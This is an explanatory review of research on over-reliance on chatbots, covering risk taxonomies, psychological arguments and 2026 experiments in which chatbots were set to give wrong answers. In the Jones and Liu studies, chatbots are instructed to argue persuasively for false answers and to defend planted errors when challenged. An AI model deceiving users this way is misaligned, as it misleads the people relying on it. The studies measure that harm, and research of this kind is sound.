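# Do Users Believe False Chatbot Answers? The Evidence on Over-reliance and Shared Trust

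## The claim that false chatbot answers mislead users and weaken trust

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. They answer questions on almost any subject, but some of their answers are false, and the false answers are usually written as fluently and confidently as the true ones. Since 2021, researchers have studied how often people believe false answers, what affects whether they do, and whether the errors could eventually weaken a society's shared trust in information.

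*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), by a group based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, uses an invented exchange to illustrate one of the 21 risks it identifies in the technology. Someone asks a chatbot how traffic rules differ between the United Kingdom and India, and it replies that Indians drive on the left and the British on the right. Both countries drive on the left, so half of the answer is wrong, and nothing in its wording shows which half.

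The claim that false chatbot answers harm society involves three steps: a model produces a falsehood, a user believes it, and shared trust in information declines, meaning that people become less willing to rely on common sources and accept common facts. Each step needs its own evidence, since a count of wrong answers doesn't show whether anyone believed them. The steps also don't have to occur in order. A user who spots the mistake may trust chatbots, or anything on a screen, a little less afterwards without holding a false belief, while a user who believes the answer and never learns it was wrong loses no trust.

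Research on the second link distinguishes over-reliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which means rejecting an answer when it is right. Under-reliance does harm too, though that harm draws less attention. Someone with calibrated reliance depends on a chatbot where it does well and checks it where it does badly. Automation bias, one of several causes of over-reliance, is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking, so that its errors pass into one's decisions. Over-reliance is not quite the same as false belief, since the traveller might copy the answer into a quiz just to finish it, without believing it, or might believe it for years and never act on it.

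### The 2021 claim

Weidinger and colleagues sorted their 21 risks into six areas. The third area is misinformation, and its first entry, risk III.1, is titled "Disseminating false or misleading information". They write that a false answer can give a user a false belief, which they would class as deception and a threat to personal autonomy. It can also make someone more confident in an unfounded opinion they already held, and so increase polarisation. Their broadest claim is that, at scale, misinformed individuals and machine-made misinformation "may amplify distrust and undermine society's shared epistemology", that is, the common ways a society settles what is true. They add that this could damage democratic decision-making.

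The claim that false chatbot answers mislead users and weaken trust does not explain how misinforming individuals would lead to distrust. People who believe what chatbots tell them are showing trust, so distrust would need a further cause. Users might discover that an answer was wrong, or groups with incompatible beliefs might each conclude that the other's sources are worthless.

They are much more thorough on the first link. A language model assigns likelihoods to strings of words, and a likely sentence need not be true. The training text includes novels, jokes and lies. Training only on true sentences would not solve this problem, because a model that has learned "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may rate "Leila owns a cat" as quite probable. Some sentences, such as one naming the current president, are true at one time and false at another, and the text alone often does not show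 when they are true.

The entry is labelled "observed risk", with a note that the problem is well documented, but the documented examples are of models making mistakes. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gave high likelihoods to false claims, and larger models did worse. GPT-3 also tended to name common places such as "America" when the right answer was an obscure one, in one case a town in Namibia. None of these examples involves a user, so they establish that models produce falsehoods, but not whether anyone believed them or trusted anything less as a result.

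A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), came out at a conference in June 2022, about six months later. It helps explain the label by defining observed risks as those that have "already been evidenced in LMs", which doesn't require evidence of an effect on people. By that definition, it is fair to call falsehoods an observed risk. But the paper lists over-reliance that comes from treating a chatbot as human-like among its "anticipated" risks, those not yet seen but likely enough to merit attention.

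The revised III.1 also dropped the word "deception" and the passage on democratic decision-making, but kept the sentence about distrust and shared epistemology. It updated the evidence, which partly reversed the earlier picture. Larger models now did better on balance at factual questions, though they remained unreliable, particularly on common misconceptions. This evidence, too, concerns only the models' accuracy.

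### Is a model that is right 99% of the time the greater hazard?

Besides listing harms, Weidinger and colleagues make one argument in the 2021 entry. They suggest that a model that gives correct answers 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is correct 50% of the time, because people would come to rely heavily on the more accurate model and its mistakes would then have more serious consequences. The argument has obvious appeal, and it matters because, if it holds, making models more accurate could make the problem worse.

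The number of false beliefs a model causes is a simple product:

*false beliefs = answers given × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that users believe*

Suppose users believe everything the 99% model produces, so that its one error in 100 answers creates one false belief. The 50% model makes 50 errors in 100 answers, so it causes fewer false beliefs only if users believe less than one in 50 of those errors, or under 2%. Such extreme suspicion would require users either to know the subject already or to ignore the model altogether, in which case they would also reject nearly all of its 50 right answers. It is hard to see why such users would keep asking it questions.

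The calculation already allows for automation bias, the tendency to check a machine less because it is usually reliable. It assumes the most extreme case, in which users of the better model check nothing.

The argument therefore has to rest on heavier use and higher stakes, and the phrase about heavy reliance and serious consequences suggests that its proponents had these in mind. Suppose users believe one in five of the weaker model's errors, so that it causes ten false beliefs per 100 answers. The better model then does more total harm if people ask it more than ten times as many questions, ask about matters where a mistake is more than ten times as harmful, or do some of both. This could well happen, since few people would take a drug dose from a system that is wrong half the time. But it depends on how people use chatbots, which the 2021 paper does not measure. The comparison also counts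 only harm, leaving out the 99 true answers in every 100 that the better model gives. Weidinger and colleagues state plainly that they set benefits aside.

The 2022 version drops the comparison from III.1 but keeps a milder form of it in the introduction, where Weidinger and colleagues write that better output on some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation on others. This claim is more defensible and easier to test, since it concerns trust that spreads from subjects where a model is good to subjects where it is bad.

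### Why people might believe a chatbot

In 2023, Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin, gave a fuller account of the second link in an essay in *Science*. Birhane had also co-written both versions of the risk taxonomy. Kidd and Birhane used findings from several areas of psychology to reason about how fabricated answers would affect human beliefs. None of the experiments described below measured what chatbot users believe, so the argument is an inference from other settings, and how far it holds depends on how similar those settings are to chatbot use.

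Kidd and Birhane argue that people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they learn from someone who seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers signal doubt by saying "I think", hesitating or correcting themselves. A chatbot gives no such signals, so its errors should do more damage than a person's if both make errors equally often.

The study they cite, *Learning words from knowledgeable versus ignorant speakers* (Sabbagh and Baldwin, 2001), tested how young children learn words. A speaker taught two made-up words to forty-eight 3- and 4-year-olds, who learned better when the speaker expressed knowledge of what the words meant. In a second study, the speaker always sounded unsure, but had either made the object himself, and so presumably knew what it was, or got it from a friend. Four-year-olds learned better from the maker, which suggests that they considered what the speaker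 was in a position to know as well as his hesitant manner. A chatbot poses the opposite problem, because it sounds sure with no guarantee of knowledge. *Do children interpret informants’ confidence as person-specific or situational?* tested the effect of manner more directly. When learning new words, 4- and 5-year-olds relied on how confident a speaker seemed at that moment, while younger children did not do so systematically. This supports the direction of the first step, but a preschooler learning a word is very different from an adult judging a claim about tax law or history.

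Kidd and Birhane's 2023 description of chatbots as systems that never express uncertainty is also out of date. Chatbots now sometimes hedge, decline to answer or point to a source. That doesn't refute the argument, but it means experimenters can vary whether a chatbot expresses uncertainty instead of treating its absence as a fixed property.

Kidd and Birhane next argue that people readily see minds where there are none, citing Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In that study, 34 undergraduates watched a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door, then wrote down what happened. All but one, who described the film in geometric terms, described living beings, mostly people, and 19 of them told a connected story, typically of two men fighting over a woman. Kidd and Birhane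 infer that people who see a chatbot as an intentional, knowledgeable agent will take up its information faster and with more certainty. The study does not support that inference, because the shapes made no assertions and so it could not test whether seeing something as an agent makes people believe what it says. Kidd and Birhane also cite the study for the claim that confident and knowledgeable agents sway people more, which it did not examine.

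The evidence that repetition increases belief is far better. People judge statements they have met before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Fazio, Pillai and Patel tested this outside the laboratory in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, sending trivia to people's phones in five text messages a day for 15 days. Some statements were true ("Kingston is the capital of Jamaica") and some false ("Lima is the capital of Chile"). By the end, each of the 435 participants had seen the key statements 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and rated each for truth on a six-point scale. Belief rose with the logarithm of the number of viewings, so the first repetitions added most and later ones still added something. Repetition raised belief in true and false statements alike, with false ones staying about 0.9 points lower, even though the researchers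 had told everyone in advance that some of the statements were false.

Kidd and Birhane cite this experiment for the claim that repetition makes statements seem truer even when they contradict what a person already knows. That goes a little further than the experiment, because Fazio and colleagues chose statements that people generally did not know. However, Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, point to earlier work that found the effect for statements contradicting prior knowledge. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the effect as robust from the age of 5 to 80 and across trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

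Chatbots may not supply the repetition that the illusory truth effect requires. A person usually asks a question once, and because language models draw each answer from a range of probable ones, two people who ask the same thing may get different falsehoods. Kidd and Birhane expect exposure to grow as companies build models into search engines and phones, and as model-written text fills the web and becomes training material for later models. But greater exposure could produce the effect only if people kept encountering the same fabrication.

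The part of the argument most specific to chatbots is about curiosity. People turn to chatbots when they are uncertain, which is when their minds are easiest to change. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and pay less attention to later evidence, so a false answer would be hard to correct.

Kidd and Birhane base this on *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (Martí, Mollica and colleagues, 2018), which Kidd co-wrote. In its first experiment, 552 people tried to work out the meaning of "daxxy", an invented word for shapes that fit a hidden rule about features such as colour and size. After each guess they learned whether they were right, then reported whether they were certain what the word meant. Their accuracy over the last five items was the best predictor of certainty, accounting for 58% of the variance. Most measures of how far the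 evidence had narrowed the possible meanings predicted certainty less well.

If that result carried over to chatbots, it would lend some support to the worry about the 99% model, since a run of good answers might make users too sure of the next one. But Martí and colleagues never gave anyone a false answer and then tried to correct it. Kidd and Birhane also cite a trivia experiment from Kidd's laboratory, but its main analysis left out the trials in which people had felt sure of a wrong guess, which are the most relevant ones here. The claim that a chatbot's error resists correction was a reasonable guess in 2023.

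The last step in the claim is that if many people absorb the same fabrication from the same system, they can pass it among themselves "in perpetuity". Experiments in which each person learns from the one before suggest that this is too strong as a general rule. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, an algorithm introduced good solutions that ran against human biases. People picked them up, but the solutions were quickly lost as people passed them on, unless the algorithm kept reappearing. A falsehood that fits what people already think might last much longer. How long an error lasts therefore seems to depend on its content and on how often people go back to its source.

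Kidd and Birhane's essay also bears less on shared trust than one might expect. It warns that people will trust too much and come to hold the same false beliefs, whereas Weidinger and colleagues feared a society that no longer agrees on its facts. People who have all learned the same error from one chatbot still agree with each other. The two arguments are compatible, but support for the claim that chatbots spread false beliefs does not count as support for the claim that they weaken agreement on facts.

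### What the argument predicts

Kidd and Birhane knew that the direct evidence was missing. They called for studies of how generative models affect beliefs, and for independent audits that would record how knowledgeable users think a system is and how far they trust its output, along with how often it fabricates. Their reasoning yields several predictions that such studies could contradict:

- People will often adopt a chatbot's wrong answer, and will do so less often when the chatbot expresses doubt.
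- The same wrong answer will persuade more people when it comes in human-like conversation than when it comes as a search result.
- People who were unsure before they asked will shift further than people who already had an answer in mind.
- A correction will work less well after someone has accepted the wrong answer than the same information would have worked beforehand.
- Meeting one fabrication repeatedly will deepen belief in it.
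- Users who have heard grand claims about a system's abilities will accept more of its errors.
- Children will be more susceptible than adults.

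## Experiments in which the chatbot was made to give wrong answers

To test Kidd and Birhane's predictions, researchers need to control when a chatbot is wrong. In ordinary use, a chatbot may err mostly on hard questions that people might have got wrong anyway, so counting the errors people accepted would not show how much harm those errors did. Researchers therefore have the chatbot give wrong answers to randomly chosen questions, or show people a wrong answer recorded earlier, and compare the results with those of people who had no chatbot. Any difference beyond chance is the effect of the wrong answers, separate from any benefit from correct ones. Three teams reported such experiments in 2026.

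### Puzzles with an optional assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people quickly guess 10, according to a CUHK Business School article on the test.

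Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI answer with minimal scrutiny.

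People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. People with the assistant were more confident on average than people working alone (77.0 against 65.3 out of 100), although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

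The 79.8% overstates the share of people whom a wrong answer misled. It leaves out the 47% of planted errors that people never saw because they didn't open the chat. The planted error was also the answer many people would have given anyway, since those working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. If someone had already settled on 10 cents and asked the assistant to confirm it, they still count as having followed a wrong answer.

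The wrong answers caused a loss of about 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. Wharton Executive Education (2026) rounds this to 15 points and describes it as the loss when people consulted the assistant, but it is an average over everyone who could have consulted it. If the assistant made no difference to people who left the chat closed, the loss among those who opened it was about 27 points. This effect is large, but much smaller than readers might infer from the 79.8% figure.

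The term "cognitive surrender" also goes a little beyond the data. Shaw and Nave classified each case by the answer people gave, which shows over-reliance but not how much they thought before answering. Some people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

The same figures show how accurate an assistant would have to be before access to it did more good than harm. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, then:

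*average score with access = 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)*

This equals the unaided score of 45.8 when *p* is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 0.36. On these figures, access helps on average once the assistant is right more than about 36% of the time. People could gain from an assistant less accurate than they are because a wrong answer doesn't lower the score on a question they would have got wrong anyway, and because people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

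The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the assistant's accuracy, which contradicts the argument about the 99% and 50% models. The result also depends on which questions the chatbot gets wrong. If it erred on questions people would otherwise get right, its accuracy would need to be much higher.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle that each participant did without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not make people noticeably more likely to accept the assistant's wrong answers. They followed 72.3% of the ones they saw, compared with 74.6% without a limit. But when they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one. In the pooled data from all three studies, people under time pressure who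 consulted the assistant when it was wrong answered correctly only 6.2% of the time. In another 13.8% of cases, they rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one.

Study 3 tested pay and feedback together on 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle solved correctly, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0% in the group with neither pay nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. This is closer to calibrated reliance, although they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same group received both pay and feedback, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

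Pay and feedback also made people much better at the puzzle they did alone, raising accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy rose less, from 30.7% to 45.5%. A wrong answer from the assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with pay and feedback and 12 points without. The difference could be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the loss. The break-even accuracy also rose, from about 31% to about 53%, because people who try harder get more answers right on their own and so need a more accurate assistant.

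### Film questions and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that measured whether people would rather give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. The 3,132 participants, recruited online, were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. In Study 1a, participants could put the questions to the live model. In the later studies, they saw one of three recorded answers to each question. Participants in every study could suspend judgment.

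People in Study 1a suspended judgment on 36% of the questions without the assistant and 6% with it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figure fell from 44% to 3%. In the three later studies, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right unaided and 9.2% right with the assistant. Study 2 also measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

A score of 9.2% is about what someone would get by copying every suggestion. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, appear to match answers the researchers accepted as correct, so copying all 18 would give a score of roughly 11%.

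The drop in "I don't know" responses may have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. Someone who has no idea what Monica drives, and who thinks chatbots are usually right, has a decent reason to write "Fiat 500" after a chatbot gives that answer. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of over-reliance, because two-thirds of the right answers disappeared, so people must have dropped answers they already had or stopped trying to remember.

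Studies 2 to 4 added payoffs for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. In Study 2, people with the assistant still suspended judgment only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people without it. The results imply that people with the assistant lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for those without it.

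In Study 3 a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, and payment had more effect. Payment raised "I don't know" responses from 2% to 8% among people who had the assistant and from 32% to 41% among those who didn't. People with money at stake also asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and got more answers right (16% instead of 11%). Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the assistant would weaken the effect of money on suspending judgment, but none of the three studies found this.

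In Study 4, participants could not choose whether to ask for advice. It appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. Suspended judgments fell from 35% to 1% without money and from 39% to 7% with it, almost the same as when people had to request the advice. This rules out one explanation of the earlier results, that only the people most inclined to trust a chatbot consult it.

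None of the five experiments included an assistant that was usually right, so they don't provide a break-even figure. They also don't rule out that people would have treated good advice on these questions just as uncritically.

### Advisers with a track record

People usually return to the same chatbot many times, so their trust could depend on how accurate it has been. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The chatbot (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) was told to be persuasive and allowed to say false things. In the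 first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students were told the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser persuaded 95% of them if it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. In Experiment 2, 128 students were not told the correct answers, and the adviser's record made almost no difference (90%, 88% and 89%).

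These rates are high partly because the final question was one the student had been very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students in Experiment 1 would have switched by chance. The adviser was also right on about half of the final questions, so some students who switched were right to do so.

In Experiment 3, a harder test, the final question for each of 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students had a conversation in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer, while others saw only a one-line hint stating that answer as the adviser's choice. The table gives the share who gave up their correct answer.

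| Adviser's earlier answers | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the differences between good and bad advisers could be due to chance. With feedback, students reasonably trusted the good adviser far more, so its wrong advice led two-thirds of them to abandon something they had known. This supports part of the worry about the 99% model, that people put up little resistance to a rare error from a source with a good record.

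Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. This only loosely fits Kidd and Birhane's prediction about human-like conversation. The hints gave no reasons, so the conversations may have persuaded more students because they included arguments.

### Does a chatbot have to earn trust?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. They had expected the reverse, sharing the common assumption that people start out wary of a machine and come to trust it as it proves accurate. In Experiment 4, which recruited adults online and gave them all feedback, GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with someone, before it had any track record. After four right answers it won 90%, which was not a significant rise. After two right and two wrong answers, it won 55%.

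The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half may be too strong, because a rate that starts at 83% has little room to rise. Confirmed accuracy does seem to add trust when there is more room. In Experiment 3, where people had firm beliefs to overcome, the good adviser persuaded 67% of students who had seen its record confirmed and 38% of those who had not. The rate also rose, from 74% to 90%, in an extra analysis of Experiment 4 that compared true and false claims more fairly.

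Experiment 4 also bears on whether machines sway people more than humans do. Some participants had another participant as their adviser instead of GPT-5. Human advisers won 50% of the first disagreements and 65% across all conversations, while GPT-5 won 83% on both measures. Having a good record barely increased how often human advisers won.

But the human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge. They had to argue against their own original answer about half the time, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A physics teacher might have done much better. The gap in persuasion also doesn't show that people defer to machines as such. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and those who mistook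 a human for an AI were persuaded about as often as those who guessed correctly.

True claims were more persuasive than false ones mainly when people were confident in their original answer. Across the four experiments, the advantage of a true claim was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Unsure people could be persuaded of either true or false answers, which is a problem because they are the most likely to ask. True claims had no advantage when they were presented as one-line hints. Part of their advantage in conversation may have arisen because models assigned a false answer abandoned it in 8% of conversations, while models assigned a true one almost never did.

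Students often resisted an adviser's false claims without losing trust in it. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback accepted 81% of true claims and only 48% of false ones when the adviser disagreed with them. Yet by the final question they trusted the bad adviser no less than the good one. In Experiment 1, students rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still took its side at the end. Over a single session, students came to rely less on a bad adviser only when someone confirmed that it was wrong, whereas the claim about shared trust might lead one to expect that catching its mistakes would be enough.

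### Who resists wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who reported more trust in AI did worse when the assistant was wrong. However, they reported their trust after the puzzles, so following the assistant may have both resulted from trust and increased it. People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, resisted wrong answers better, though in Study 2 intelligence did not predict whether people followed the assistant.

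Jones and colleagues similarly found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoying effortful thinking were about 4 points less likely to be persuaded. Those who rated themselves as knowing more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on those subjects. Feedback had a much larger effect than these differences between people, cutting the bad adviser's success in Experiment 3 from 48% to 21%.

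### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The error rates in all these experiments were artificial. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, Marcoccia and colleagues' assistant was almost always wrong, and Jones and colleagues fixed each adviser's early record in advance. In their Experiment 4, two confirmed mistakes in four conversations made people much less willing to follow GPT-5, but someone using an accurate chatbot may seldom see that many mistakes confirmed so quickly. Jones and colleagues' advisers were also trying to win. A chatbot that makes a mistake by accident may back down when a user objects, so the persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes.

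Participants were mostly not allowed to check answers elsewhere. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted looking things up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people checked. The results therefore show what people do with only a chatbot and their own knowledge, and are weak evidence about people who can easily look things up. Participants also had little at stake, either 10 or 20 cents an answer or no money at all. Even those sums changed behaviour, at least alongside feedback or reminders, so people may be more careful about something like a drug dose than they were in these experiments.

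All three teams measured answers and confidence during the experiment. A person who types that Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* wears her hair in finger waves may believe it, or may be repeating the only suggestion available. The high confidence ratings suggest belief, but no team asked participants again weeks later. The teams also didn't test Kidd and Birhane's prediction that a correction works less well once a person has accepted the error.

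## Automation bias at work, and attempts to reduce it

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, then working with NASA, examined what happened when cockpit computers took over some of the monitoring that pilots had done by eye. They distinguished two kinds of mistake such an aid can cause. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

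In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes one of their experiments, which measured both. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by checking them.

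Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none. Yet they underestimated the aid, judging it to be about 82% accurate when it was 94% accurate. People can evidently over-rely on a system they underrate, perhaps because checking the gauges takes effort and the aid makes it seem unnecessary.

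The aid still helped overall, raising the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. Students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. If students had behaved the same way however accurate the aid was, it would have had to fail on roughly one event in five before it lowered the average score. Shaw and Nave's puzzle assistant could be wrong far more often than that and still help, because their participants did much worse unaided than these students did.

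Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They could have checked five other signs, and they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a further experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Presumably it is easier to learn to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing. They also found that two-person crews did no better than individuals.

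*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies from several fields, focusing on software that advises clinicians. Most of the research found that such software improved performance overall, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have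 done with no advice.

### How chatbots differ from cockpit aids

The student pilots could check the aid by glancing at a perfectly reliable gauge next to it. A chatbot user usually has to find another source, read it and decide whether to believe it, and so has more reason to skip the check. A chatbot can also justify a wrong answer when asked, whereas an alarm gives no reasons. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

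A chatbot also has no fixed task. The cockpit aid watched the same gauges whatever the student did, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user tells it and asks for. If someone leaves out a symptom, the chatbot may give a sensible answer to an incomplete description. Omission errors are harder to recognise too, because nobody has a list of everything the chatbot should have mentioned.

### Doctors, patients and researchers

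*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

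Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Half of their cases contained an error, so the drop in performance on those cases was probably about twice as large as these average differences.

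Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but the comparison doesn't quite support that. Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, and one group's version was always right. Some of the gap may therefore come from the other group missing out on correct advice, rather than from the errors misleading them. A third group with no chatbot would have separated the two effects.

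*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) summarises a much larger trial, published by Bean and colleagues in 2026. In the trial, 1,298 members of the public worked on ten medical scenarios, using either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever resources they would normally use. They had to identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the models managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%, which was no better than people without them.

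Believing a wrong answer and failing to use a right one both lead to bad decisions, but they need different remedies. Bean and colleagues' models could name the right condition nearly every time, so most of the 60-point gap must reflect knowledge the models had that did not inform users' decisions. Users may have described the scenario incompletely and received a worse answer as a result, or they may have received the right answer and not used it. Only the second is under-reliance, and warning users to trust chatbots less would not help with either problem.

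Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on omission errors from 288 researchers randomly assigned to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science study from its data and code, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Errors counted as major if they could affect the study's conclusions. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they wished, and others had to work entirely through ChatGPT, without reading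 the article or code themselves.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in minor errors could be. The researchers using ChatGPT seem to have made omission errors, overlooking problems that it did not point out, but the trial does not establish this. Among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors rather than more, though with so few teams this was not statistically significant. The teams worked in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% figure is weak evidence about more recent models.

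### What over-reliant users do

Most experiments record only the final answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people as they worked with a version of GPT-4 that gave planted errors. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's article summary had 11 planted errors and its travel advice 20. When participants challenged an error, the chatbot defended it, claiming for example that matches are crucial on the Moon because oxygen is limited there.

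In the trip-planning task, people who let many errors through typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little afterwards. People who let few through pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text. In the other tasks, careful users tended to read the article before turning to the chatbot, or to read the chatbot's ranking once and then make their own, while over-reliant users went back to it for each item.

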